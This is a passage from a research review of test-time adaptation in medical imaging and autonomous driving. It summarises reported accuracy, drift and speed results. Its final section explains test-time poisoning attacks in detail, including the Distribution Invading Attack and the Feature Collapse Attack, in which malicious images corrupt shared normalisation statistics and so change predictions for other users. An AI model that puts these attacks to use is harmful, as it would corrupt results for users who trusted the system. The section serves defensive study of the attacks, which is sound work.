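Jiang and colleagues' method updates the model only if the model's uncertainty in the most uncertain fifth of a video frame's pixels exceeds a fixed threshold. It also compares the prediction with the one for the previous frame, after correcting for movement. To test whether this comparison helped, they made the method and a simpler version without it update on exactly the same 24.2% of frames. The Dice scores were 0.886967 and 0.886966, so the comparison made no practical difference. They also point out that exceeding the threshold shows that a frame is difficult for the model, but not that an update will help.

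Jhawar and Wang's method, HD-TTA, makes two decisions for each scan. It first checks whether the predicted tumour is suspiciously small (under 300 voxels, the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels) or whether more than 5% of it has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If neither is true, HD-TTA keeps the original prediction.

Otherwise, HD-TTA produces two alternative outlines. One is smoother, with stray fragments pulled towards the tumour's centre, and the other grows until it meets a visible edge. HD-TTA chooses the larger outline only if the added tissue is about as bright as the confident core of the tumour, which under its formula means that their average brightnesses are within about half a standard deviation of each other. If they aren't, it uses the compact outline. The method adjusts only the scores for that scan, not the network's weights.

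The results depended heavily on the kind of tumour. All the adapted predictions below start from the average over mirrored copies:

| Patients | Method | Dice | HD95 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 children | Frozen model | 0.865 | 8.2 mm | 0.829 |
| 99 children | Frozen model, mirrored copies | 0.870 | 6.6 mm | 0.834 |
| 99 children | HD-TTA | 0.873 | 5.4 mm | 0.863 |
| 144 with meningioma | Frozen model | 0.128 | 73.5 mm | 0.138 |
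| 144 with meningioma | Frozen model, mirrored copies | 0.132 | 72.2 mm | 0.146 |
| 144 with meningioma | HD-TTA | 0.106 | 64.6 mm | 0.196 |

In the children, mirrored copies alone account for more than half of the improvement in HD95 over the plain frozen model. HD-TTA adds the rest, mainly by removing false tumour regions. Deciding whether to adapt a scan mattered more than choosing which outline to use. When Jhawar and Wang made HD-TTA adapt every scan, the Dice score fell to 0.854 because it trimmed real tumour from outlines that were already good. When they always used the compact outline for flagged scans, the average results were the same as the full method's. Always letting the outline grow reduced the Dice score to 0.822.

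Meningiomas grow in different places from gliomas and look different on the scan, and the network could barely find them. HD-TTA flagged 99.3% of these scans. It made the outlines more precise and their boundaries more accurate, but reduced the Dice score further. On average, only about a fifth of what it outlined was tumour. This high flag rate is more useful here as a reason to stop using the model than as a trigger for adaptation. Even where adaptation helps, it takes about 22 seconds per flagged scan on the graphics card in this study.

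Other single-case methods adapt to every scan but restrict what can change. *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied patients who lack an MRI sequence that requires an injected contrast agent, for example because severe kidney disease rules out the injection. The network estimates the missing information from the other sequences, then makes a few entropy-minimising updates to its normalisation scales and shifts for each new scan.

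The network was trained on the 2021 edition of a brain-tumour dataset and tested on the 2023 edition. Adaptation raised the Dice score from 0.864 to 0.879 according to the paper's table, or from 0.875 to 0.890 according to its text. The gain is 0.015 either way, about half the accuracy lost between the two editions. Two editions of one dataset are likely to resemble each other more than data from two hospitals would, so this is a fairly easy test.

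### Classifying tissue and X-rays

Diagnostic models also show small average gains and occasional serious failures. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen adaptation methods with an unadapted model on images of lymph nodes and bowel tissue, using five networks and 2,958 runs. It measured accuracy by AUC, which for a two-way decision is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen tumour image a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one.

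Averaged over all runs, thirteen of the sixteen methods changed the AUC by 0.002 or less, and none raised it by more than 0.001. The other three lowered it by 0.016, 0.039 and 0.134. This is stronger evidence than Huang's draft provides that adaptation may bring no benefit, but three of the five networks kept most of their weights fixed by design, which left many methods little to change.

Nielen and colleagues found much larger gains on images from the same lymph-node collection. They measured balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged across classes, for every pairing of a training hospital with a new one. One of their two networks scored 87.4% without adaptation and 87.9% with Tent. It scored 94.8% with the ROID method and 96.5% with their own correction, which keeps the most common prediction from dominating the updates.

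The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images. If a new scanner makes every image look slightly more normal, the ranking can stay the same while many tumours drop below the cut-off for a positive result. Adaptation that corrects this raises accuracy and leaves the AUC unchanged. That gain would matter to a clinic that acts on positive and negative results. With some labelled local cases, the clinic could also get the same gain by moving the cut-off.

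Tent's average gain was half a point, but on a substantial share of the hospital pairs its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between tumour and normal. Adaptation also helped little on tasks that the network had barely learned. On mammograms, where guessing gives 50%, the best method raised the same network's accuracy from 59.4% to 62.7%. On three types of brain tumour, where guessing gives 33%, the best method raised it from 42.9% to 44.4%.

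Adapting a model to chest X-rays is more complicated because one patient can have several conditions at once. *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's predictions to estimate which conditions tend to occur together, then gives images that depart from this pattern less influence on the updates. The paper reports consistent improvements over established methods. The approach could work less well for patients with unusual combinations of disease, since their images depart from the pattern even when the model's predictions are correct.

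Accuracy can also barely change while the model's stated confidence becomes misleading. Bahumanya and colleagues found 54 runs in which the AUC changed by less than 0.02 but the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy grew by more than five percentage points. The methods LAME and T3A produced 51 of them. A clinic that sends only low-confidence cases to a specialist could send the wrong ones, and checking AUC alone would not reveal the problem.

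Maps showing which parts of an image influenced a prediction do not guard against this. LAME and T3A adjust only the last step of the prediction, so their maps stayed exactly the same even as their confidence became less reliable. With other methods, the maps changed considerably but accuracy did not. No pathologists read the images in this study, so it does not show whether such changes affect a pathologist's trust or diagnosis. Bahumanya and colleagues recommend testing that in prospective studies, which follow new cases as they arrive.

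### What a change in Dice means for a patient

A higher Dice score doesn't show that a doctor would make a better decision, partly because the score depends on the size of the structure. Suppose a model draws the boundary of a round tumour 1 mm too far out on every side. The Dice score is 0.93 if the tumour's radius is 20 mm, but 0.73 if it is 5 mm. A drop in the average score may therefore mean only that the new hospital's patients have smaller tumours.

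Dice also weights missed tissue and falsely included tissue equally. An outline that misses a fifth of a tumour but includes no healthy tissue scores 0.89, and so does one that covers the whole tumour and adds a quarter of its volume in healthy tissue. In radiotherapy, the first error could leave part of the tumour untreated, while the second could expose healthy tissue to radiation.

A model can miss a small lesion while barely affecting its overlap score. If a patient has one tumour with a radius of 20 mm and another with a radius of 3 mm, a model that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second scores 0.998. The missed tumour might change the whole treatment plan. A study of adaptation for this purpose would need to count the lesions found and missed as well as measuring overlap.

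Adaptation can improve one measure of accuracy while worsening another. In MedSeg-TTA, Tent raised the Dice score for livers on CT from 0.660 to 0.692, but HD95 grew from 13.9 to 23.1, so some parts of the boundary moved much further from the correct position. On chest X-rays, Tent raised the Dice score from 0.909 to 0.933 by drawing larger outlines. Sensitivity rose from 0.853 to 0.961 while precision fell from 0.985 to 0.913, so whether the larger outlines are an improvement depends on how they will be used.

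Liu and colleagues argue that better tumour boundaries matter clinically because doctors use them to plan treatment and monitor its effects. That is plausible, but they measured the boundaries and not the treatment plans. A direct test would compare the quantity that doctors act on, such as the change in a tumour's volume between two scans. Researchers would also need to know how much two experts' outlines of the same scan differ, since a gain of 0.01 may be smaller than that difference.

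An average can also hide which patients benefit. The 60 African brain scans in MedSeg-TTA differ from the original ones in both equipment and patients, so it is unclear whether the rise from 0.595 to 0.641 came from correcting for differences in scanners or in patients. A particular risk of continual adaptation is that the average improves while results for a smaller group get worse, because the most common patients in the stream have the most influence on the updates. To detect this, a hospital would need expert outlines for enough patients in each group, and would have to repeat the check as the model changed.

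## Accuracy gained and lost in autonomous driving

In driving, adaptation recovers the most accuracy after a change of lidar or in thick fog, and the least at night. As in medical imaging, a method that helps at first can leave a model worse than its frozen version if it runs long enough. It is much less certain that adaptation makes driving safer, because in most tests the adapted model never controls a vehicle.

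### A continuous stream, a deadline and a plan

HD-TTA takes 22 seconds to process a difficult brain scan, which would be far too long in a car. Maharana and colleagues use the example of a car travelling at 60 miles per hour to explain why a vehicle needs immediate predictions. At that speed, it covers about 27 metres every second. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reports that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, are too slow for real-time control. Its system uses faster processing for control and uses the slower model only for general hints about unusual scenes.

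The images also arrive one after another, and a car can't wait to collect a large batch. At ten frames a second, 16 frames take 1.6 seconds, and in that time a car at 60 miles per hour travels 43 metres.

Errors in perception also carry over into planning. Many research systems are now end-to-end: one network turns sensor data into a planned path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests one such system, UniAD, with heavy noise added to its camera images. The noise increased the average distance between the system's planned positions and those of the recorded car from 0.94 to 1.38 metres. It also raised the collision rate of the plans from 0.29% to 0.95%.

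### Segmentation and detection in bad weather

Most research on adaptation for driving concerns perception alone. A standard segmentation test takes a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear daytime street photographs, and adapts it to ACDC, whose photographs show real fog, night, rain and snow. The usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover together, then averages over the classes.

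The frozen model scores 56.7%. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent also scored 56.7% on its first pass through the four conditions, then fell to 55.9% on the second pass and 55.0% on the third. CoTTA stayed at 58.6%. Newer methods score higher. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports 62.9%, and the method in *Dance Across Shifts* (2026), which also uses a few synthetic street scenes, rose from 61.7% to 62.1% over three passes.

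Some of these methods help little at night, which the averages don't show. The frozen model scored 69.1% in fog but only 40.3% at night. CoTTA raised the night score by less than a point, and Tent had lowered it to 37.8% by the third pass. Labelled data seems to help much more than adaptation. A model trained with ACDC's own labels reached 75.1% in *LiDSeg* (2026), but it used a different network, so the comparison is rough.

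Segmentation models can still lose accuracy when they adapt over long runs. Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA repeatedly through a simulated drive from day into night. Its accuracy declined over time at the default learning rate and at every other rate they tried except the lowest. A version with a fixed teacher was less sensitive to the learning rate.

Object detection shows larger gains and a similar decline. *CD-Buffer* (Song, Kim and Hwang, 2026) adapts a camera-based detector by comparing its internal features with averages saved from training. It switches off the channels that differ most and adds small trainable layers to compensate. This raised mean average precision from 21.3 to 44.8 in simulated fog with 50 metres of visibility, from 16.5 to 24.5 in real fog, and from 4.8 to 8.9 at night, which is still very poor.

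Song and colleagues also ran several methods ten times through three levels of fog without resetting them. These are the scores in the lightest fog, with 150 metres of visibility:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ActMAD | 64.7 | 61.0 | 54.1 | 46.7 |
| WHW | 65.5 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| BufferTTA | 52.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
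| CD-Buffer | 69.9 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 63.5 |

ActMAD, which updates all the detector's weights, began 14 points above the frozen model and ended almost 4 points below it. CD-Buffer stayed ahead but lost 7 points from its peak. BufferTTA showed almost no benefit in the first round but was still improving in the tenth. ActMAD also lowered the score from 69.0 to 64.6 in a test with moderate simulated rain.

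Lidar detectors can gain even more, because a new sensor changes the spacing of the points they work with. *FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) separates the shapes in a lidar scan into coarse and fine components. It uses the most stable components to produce pseudo-labels and trains the detector to ignore variation in the others. For a detector trained on nuScenes (drives recorded in Boston and Singapore) and tested on KITTI, which has a different lidar and different streets, the method raised average precision for cars from 13.8 to 54.7. A detector trained with KITTI's labels reached 73.5. When only the weather changed, the gains were much smaller, from 67.7 to 71.3 in heavy simulated fog and from 59.3 to 64.9 in snow.

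The older methods failed on some combinations of shifts. When a detector trained on Waymo's data was tested on KITTI scans with motion blur, Tent reduced its score from 10.2 to 7.4.

Speed is a serious obstacle for the more accurate lidar methods. On a powerful desktop graphics card, Tent took 88 milliseconds per scan, FIND took 194, and MOS, the strongest earlier method in most of these tests, took 3,088. A lidar that scans ten times a second allows 100 milliseconds per scan, so only Tent could keep up. Smaller updates may solve this. The method in *No Adaptation Without Observation* (2026) updates 0.72% of a lidar segmentation model's parameters in about 30 milliseconds per frame. It raised mIoU by 3.1 points when a model trained on KITTI was used on nuScenes, and by 9.3 points when a model trained on nuScenes was used on KITTI.

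### How P²-TTA adapts perception and planning together

Making perception more confident does not necessarily improve the driving plan, so Fang and colleagues designed P²-TTA to use signals from both perception and planning. For most planners, it changes only the scales and shifts of selected layer-normalisation layers.

At each frame, P²-TTA calculates a perception loss, which is the average entropy of outputs such as "there is a car here". P²-TTA then calculates a planning loss. It runs the planner again on the previous frame, reads off where the plan would have put the car by now, and compares that with where the car actually is:

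planning loss = (distance between predicted and observed position)².

The total loss is the perception loss plus the planning loss, with equal weights by default. An optimiser computes a candidate change to the adjustable parameters that should reduce this total.

P²-TTA then applies two safeguards. It first limits each parameter to within 0.005 of a running average of its past values. This average serves as a teacher but supplies no labels. The method next reruns the previous frame with the proposed parameters, keeping them if the planning loss has fallen and restoring the old ones if it has not.

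Suppose the old parameters predict a position 0.4 metres from the observed one, which gives a planning loss of 0.16. An update that reduces the distance to 0.2 metres lowers the loss to 0.04 and passes. An update that increases the distance to 0.5 metres raises the loss to 0.25, so P²-TTA rejects it even if the confidence of the perception outputs has increased.

The limit on parameter change does not prevent slow drift, because the running average moves too. With the default settings, the average can move by up to 0.001 per frame. At two frames a second, a parameter could in principle move by about 7 in an hour, while normalisation scales typically start near 1. Fang and colleagues reset the model after every 20-second nuScenes scene, so their results do not show how the method behaves on a long drive.

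### What P²-TTA recovers

Fang and colleagues report most results as a recovery rate, the share of the lost accuracy that adaptation restores:

recovery rate = (error with noise − error after adaptation) / (error with noise − error on clean images).

Noise raised UniAD's average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25 metres. Adaptation therefore reversed 0.13 metres of the 0.44-metre increase, a recovery rate of 29.5%. A negative rate means that adaptation increased the error further.

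Under heavy noise, P²-TTA recovered 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the rise in collision rate, averaged across six planners on nuScenes. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, it recovered 9.3% of the lost score across seven planners.

Average recovery percentages can mislead when a planner lost little accuracy to begin with. CoIRL-AD, one of the six nuScenes planners, lost only 2 centimetres of accuracy and recovered 94.8% of that. Excluding CoIRL-AD, the average path recovery is 24.7%. On NAVSIM, noise lowered the planners' scores by about 8.8 points on average, and adaptation restored about 0.5 points.

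The updates took only 19.9 milliseconds per frame on average, ranging from 8 for CoIRL-AD to 47 for UniAD, but they ran on data-centre graphics processors, which may be faster than a car's computer. The paper reports that P²-TTA updates 0.11% of the parameters on average, but its own counts give about 0.011%. For UniAD, the method updates 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters.

Both losses were needed to reduce collisions. When Fang and colleagues kept the safeguards but used only the planning loss, UniAD's paths moved closer to the recorded ones, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%, so a smaller path error does not by itself show that a plan is safer. With both losses, the rate fell to 0.72%. Removing the acceptance check raised it to 0.96%, slightly above the unadapted rate.

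The method also depends on the car knowing its own position. Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with errors in position and heading. With position errors of about 1 metre, UniAD recovered 57.5% of the lost path accuracy. This fell to 3.9% with errors of about 2 metres, and adaptation made the paths very slightly worse with errors of 4 metres. The three planners they tracked through each scene began to recover accuracy only after the first five frames.

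A more natural test used a planner trained only in Boston and tested in Singapore, where cars drive on the left. In one Singapore district, adaptation reduced the path error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres, compared with 0.61 in Boston, and the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. The method did no harm on average when the images were clean.

### Adapting to an uncertain plan

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used only the planner's uncertainty about where to go. Its base planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. Centaur takes 100 of these paths, sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each direction. It then divides each sum by the total and calculates the entropy of the five resulting shares.

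Centaur then adjusts the scoring part of the network to reduce the entropy, using the average gradient from four earlier frames. This tends to lower the score of a single high-scoring path when most other paths in the same direction score badly. In one example, the original planner was about to turn left into oncoming traffic at a roundabout, but after the update it turned right.

On NAVSIM, Centaur raised the score from 90.3 to 92.6. Human drivers' paths scored 94.8. Most of the improvement came from keeping a longer time to collision. A common alternative is a fallback layer, which replaces an uncertain plan with a preset safe one. Using the same measure of uncertainty, this layer scored only 64.2 because the car made very little progress.

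Sima and colleagues also collected 229 difficult scenes. On these, the average score over ten categories rose from 48 to 72. (The paper's overall figures are 56.5 and 74.1, which do not match its category scores.) This increase probably overstates the benefit, because they looked for scenes partly by ranking Hydra-MDP's own results, which favours scenes where the frozen planner did badly.

Even there, Centaur's score fell in one category, from 71.6 to 59.3 in the 11 scenes where the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians. A variant that grouped the paths differently scored 84.6 on the same scenes, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Still, a gain in the overall average would hide it.

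Like other entropy methods, Centaur can do little about mistakes the planner makes confidently. When Sima and colleagues used high entropy as a warning, it caught 62.8% of the frames in which the planner failed completely. In the other 37.2%, the planner was fairly confident in its choice.

Centaur-style updates also take longer than P²-TTA's. Hydra-MDP takes 244 milliseconds per plan on a data-centre processor, and the variant just mentioned takes about 312. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.8 metres in the additional 68 milliseconds. Adapting only on uncertain frames cut the average to 280 milliseconds and lowered the variant's NAVSIM score from 91.8 to 91.3. Because the gradients come from earlier frames, Sima and colleagues suggest calculating them on separate hardware while the planner keeps running.

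### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Nearly all the planning results above come from open-loop tests, in which the model's decisions do not affect what it sees next. On nuScenes, the planner proposed paths for drives that a human had already completed, so a bad plan never put the car in a bad position. NAVSIM simulates the planned path for a few seconds, but other road users do not react to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats NAVSIM's first version as an open-loop test.

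The nuScenes results for P²-TTA are probably optimistic because a human was driving the car. The planning loss compares the plan with where the human actually drove, which works almost like a correct label that arrives one frame late. If the planner were driving, the car would already be roughly where the planner had sent it, so the loss could be small even after a bad plan, and the acceptance check would have much less to detect.

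In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car and has to deal with the consequences. Fang and colleagues ran five planners on ten routes of Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark in which other traffic reacts. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, and both noisy columns use heavy image noise:

| Planner | Score, clean images | Score, noisy and frozen | Score, noisy and adapted | Routes with a collision, frozen → adapted |
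|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 7 → 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 7 → 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 8 → 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 7 → 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 4 → 3 |

All five planners' scores improved, which is the best evidence so far that adaptation can help a planner that is in control of the vehicle. The number of runs with a collision fell from 33 to 28 out of 50, compared with 18 on clean images. But ten routes per planner is a small sample, and one planner accounted for three of the five avoided collisions. Where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, which biases the comparison in favour of adaptation.

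*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, so a result may partly reflect the controller. The effect differed sharply between the two planners the paper tested, UniAD and VAD, neither of which appears in the table.

### Whether cars on the road adapt while driving

Waymo's public statements describe collecting driving data and training new models away from the car. Waymo (2023) says that its system learns from events across the entire fleet, which could mean either live adaptation or retraining, but other descriptions point to retraining. Scale AI's summary of a talk by Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov lists "off-board infrastructure" for training, evaluating and deploying networks as one of three essential parts of an autonomous system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*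 (2025) describes evaluating the driving system in large-scale simulation.

In a presentation for the machine-learning conference MLSys, Waymo also calls the delay in learning from its latest driving data a key challenge. That delay would matter much less if each car learned as it drove. These statements do not explicitly rule out small adjustments on board, such as new normalisation statistics, but they fit much better with a model that stays frozen between periodic updates.

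The evidence on other companies is weaker. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, like Waymo, trains its vehicles in simulation long before they reach public roads, and Transport Topics reports that Wayve and Tesla have built similar simulators. These reports show that the companies train offline, but not whether their cars' weights also change during a drive.

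## How a few malicious inputs change the results for others

In experiments with test-time poisoning on damaged photographs, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer for another user's image in more than 90% of attempts. The attacker knew a great deal about the model and its other users. One of the least realistic requirements was having the correct labels for other users' images, but later research found that the attack was as effective, or nearly so, without them.

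### Why each prediction depends on the whole batch

When a normalisation layer takes its statistics from the current batch, every image affects how the layer rescales the others. *Hear No Evil* (2025), a paper on data leaks from jointly trained models, describes the images in such a batch as "coupled".

Suppose nine people submit one image each, and one channel has the value −1 for three of the images, 0 for three and 1 for three. The mean is 0 and the variance is 6/9 = 0.667, so the layer turns a value of 1 into 1/√0.667 = 1.22. An attacker now adds a tenth image with a value of 10. The mean rises to 1 and the variance to 9.6. The benign value of 1 now equals the mean, so the layer turns it into 0.

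| Value in the channel | Normalised, nine benign images | Normalised, with the malicious image |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 10 | (absent) | 2.90 |

The higher mean has pushed all the benign values down, and the larger variance has squeezed them together. Many networks then set negative values to zero. In such a network, if the layer's learned scale is 1 and its shift is 0, this channel previously passed a value of 1.22 to the next layer for three of the nine benign images, and it now passes zero for all nine. The next layer no longer receives a signal for whatever feature this channel detects in the benign images, although nobody altered them.

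*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount. If a share s of the values lies a distance L above the benign mean, the overall mean rises by s × L. Twenty values of 10 in a batch of 200 therefore raise the mean as much as one does in a batch of ten. A single value of 10 among 200 moves the mean by only 0.05, but it still reduces the normalised benign value from 1.22 to about 0.88, because the variance depends on the square of its distance from the mean.

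The attacker's share of the batch therefore matters most, as Park and colleagues confirmed in an experiment. They made about a fifth of each batch malicious and varied the batch size from 16 to 200. A targeted attack succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts at every size. A fifth of a batch of 16 is only about three images, so small batches are easier to attack for someone who can submit only a few.

The proof assumes that an attacker can set the numbers freely, but a real attacker controls only pixels. The first layers are hard to disturb because pixel brightness has limits and each channel's statistics average over every position in the image. However, a network has many normalisation layers, and each passes its disturbed output to the next. Park and colleagues compared malicious and benign images inside a network and found that the two groups looked alike in the early layers and clearly different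 in the deeper ones, where the statistics also moved furthest from their benign values.

The weight update is a second way for one image to affect the results for others. If the model keeps its new weights, damage from a malicious image can last beyond the batch.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues designed the Distribution Invading Attack to exploit both links and stated it as a two-level optimisation. M is the set of the attacker's images, U is the set of everyone else's, and B = M ∪ U is the whole batch.

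Inner level: θ*(B) = the model after it has adapted to B.

Outer level: choose M to minimise J(θ*(M ∪ U)).

The inner level is the ordinary adaptation that the operator runs on every batch. The outer level belongs to the attacker. J is a number that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. In a targeted attack,

J = −ln p(chosen wrong label for the victim's image),

which falls as the adapted model becomes surer of that label. In an indiscriminate attack, J is the model's average loss on U with the sign reversed, so minimising J makes the model worse for everyone else. Calculating that loss requires the correct labels for U. The attacker never edits the model in either case, because the operator's own adaptation makes the change.

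Solving both levels together is slow, because every change to M also changes the adapted model. Most adaptation methods make only one small weight update per batch, so Wu and colleagues ignored that update in most of their experiments and considered only the statistics. Success rates were mostly within about a percentage point of those from the full calculation, which took about ten times as long. With this shortcut, the attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator has chosen.

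The main results therefore concern shared statistics and provide little evidence about networks with layer or group normalisation. Even in networks with batch normalisation, the shortcut works less well when the updates are larger. When Wu and colleagues raised Tent's learning rate fivefold, the success rate with five malicious images fell from 75.7% to 52.0%, although with twenty it stayed at 100%.

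### How often the attack succeeds

Wu and colleagues attacked six adaptation methods, using batches of 200 images. One method replaces only the statistics, one is Tent, and the other four train the model on different kinds of pseudo-label. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates of the targeted attack across the six:

| Benchmark | 5 malicious images (2.5%) | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
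|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | not reported | 23.2–25.9% | 45.7–55.5% | 82.9–92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | not reported | 26.1–46.8% | 71.6–93.7% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 57.9–80.8% | 92.8–99.5% | 100% | not reported |

Almost none of the attack's success is due to chance. If the attacker picks a wrong label at random, the probability that an unattacked model outputs that label is the model's error rate divided by the number of wrong labels, which is about 1% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.05% on ImageNet-C.

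ImageNet-C was far easier to attack than CIFAR-10-C, but the tests don't show why. The ImageNet-C tests used 1,000 classes instead of ten, much larger images and a different network, and any of these could matter. A tumour classifier may combine large images with only two classes, so it is unclear which benchmark is the better guide to its risk. It is also hard to predict which network will be more vulnerable, because the order can change with the number of malicious images. On CIFAR-10-C, with replaced statistics and ten malicious images, the attack succeeded in 41.7% of attempts on VGG-19 and 16.3% on a Wide ResNet. With forty malicious images, it succeeded in 79.1% of attempts on VGG-19 and 93.7% on the Wide ResNet.

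The indiscriminate attack also greatly increased errors on benign images. When 10% of an ImageNet-C batch was malicious and the model replaced only its statistics, the error rate rose from 47.8% to 79.0%. With the other five methods, it rose by 24 to 30 percentage points. On CIFAR-10-C, it took a batch that was 20% malicious to raise the error rate from 10.7% to 28.0%.

These increases can be larger than the benefit of adapting. Wu and colleagues report that adaptation improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by more than 12 points without an attack. With replaced statistics, five malicious images added 9.5 points of error and ten added 19.2. An attacker who controls one image in twenty can therefore probably make the results for everyone else in that batch worse than they would be with a frozen model.

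The attack also succeeded more often on more badly damaged images, which are the ones for which operators most want adaptation. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model being less confident on such images. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 48% of attempts on brightened images, which are fairly easy to classify, and in every attempt on images with one kind of blur. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, so the percentages are rough.

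Park and colleagues repeated the attack against seven adaptation methods, using the most severely damaged images but less computation per attack. On CIFAR-10-C, with a fifth of the batch malicious, the attack succeeded in 83.9% of attempts against the method that replaces the statistics, and in 72% to 77% against Tent, SAR and a version of EATA. The success rate was 18% to 34% against three other methods, in which the current batch only partly determines the statistics. This is good evidence that the attack works mainly through the statistics, and several defences build on this finding.

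They also tried the attack on segmentation, the closest of these experiments to a driving task. Their model was trained on real street photographs from Cityscapes and adapted to computer-generated street scenes from SYNTHIA. It processed three images at a time, one of them malicious. In 69% of attempts, the attacker made the model assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen pixel in another image. A separate indiscriminate attack reduced the mean intersection over union on the benign images from 25.4% to 17.1%.

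This shows that the dependence exists in segmentation too, but it is weak evidence of the danger on a road. The attacker controlled a third of the batch, and the model already performed poorly without an attack. Changing one pixel is also much easier than making a whole pedestrian disappear.

An attack can target one image with little effect on the rest of the batch. When Wu and colleagues also required the attack to keep the other predictions correct, it still succeeded in more than 75% of attempts on CIFAR-10-C, and accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points. In later tests, Nguyen and Nguyen also confined errors to chosen inputs while the model's overall output statistics looked normal.

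### What the attacker has to know

Wu and colleagues' attacker needs the model's current weights, the other images in the batch and, for the indiscriminate attack, the correct labels of those images. The current weights are hard for an outsider to obtain because they change with every batch, but an attack on a single batch can often succeed without them. When Park and colleagues gave the attacker only the initial weights, the targeted attack on Tent succeeded in 53.7% of attempts, compared with 72.4% with the current weights. An operator who starts from a public model should therefore assume that an attacker knows enough about the weights to pose a threat.

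The attacker's need to see the other images is a more serious obstacle. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this access might be difficult to get in practice because some users keep their images secret. Their experiments don't measure how well the attack would work without it.

The main experiments also placed no limit on what the malicious images looked like, as long as the pixel values were valid, so a person looking through the batch might well notice them. The attack still worked when the attacker could only make changes that people can barely see, but it needed more malicious images. On ImageNet-C, it took about 32 out of 200 to succeed almost every time, compared with about 16 without the limit.

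Knowing the correct labels is the least plausible of the three requirements. Rifat and colleagues object to it, but their objection applies to only part of the evidence. Wu and colleagues' highest success rates came from targeted attacks, which require the victim's image and a wrong label chosen by the attacker, but no correct labels.

### An attack that works without labels

Rifat and colleagues first tested what happens to the indiscriminate attack when the attacker has to use the model's own predictions in place of the correct labels. They then designed a replacement, the Feature Collapse Attack, which doesn't use correct labels at all. They ran all the attacks with batches of 200 images, a fifth of them malicious, and allowed only very small changes to the malicious images. These are the error rates on benign images for a model that replaces only its statistics:

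| Benchmark | No attack | Original attack, correct labels | Original attack, predicted labels | Feature Collapse Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% |

When the original attack used predicted labels instead of correct ones, it lost more than 90% of its effect on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C and about two-thirds on ImageNet-C. The Feature Collapse Attack restored 94% of the effect on ImageNet-C and 99% on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, it did about a third more damage than the original attack with correct labels. Results for Tent, EATA, SAR and one other method followed the same pattern.

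All the attacks on ImageNet-C look much weaker here than in Wu and colleagues' tests, where half as many malicious images raised the error rate by 31 points. The limit on changes to the malicious images probably explains much of the difference.

The clusters that a network's internal features form, one for each class, help explain how an attack can work without labels. Late in training, each cluster becomes very tight. The centres become evenly spaced and line up with the weights the network uses to recognise each class, as *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes. Researchers call this neural collapse, which is a normal result of long training and is unrelated to model collapse. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies the same idea to single images, whose features tend to align with the weights of their own class.

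A network like this nearly always predicts the class with the closest centre. An image near the centre of its cluster is likely to keep its predicted class after a small disturbance, while an image far from any centre is more likely to be misclassified or to change class. Distance from the centre can therefore roughly substitute for the information in labels. An attacker can estimate the centres from the batch by grouping its images by predicted class. A few wrong predictions shift an estimated centre slightly, but the estimate is still useful.

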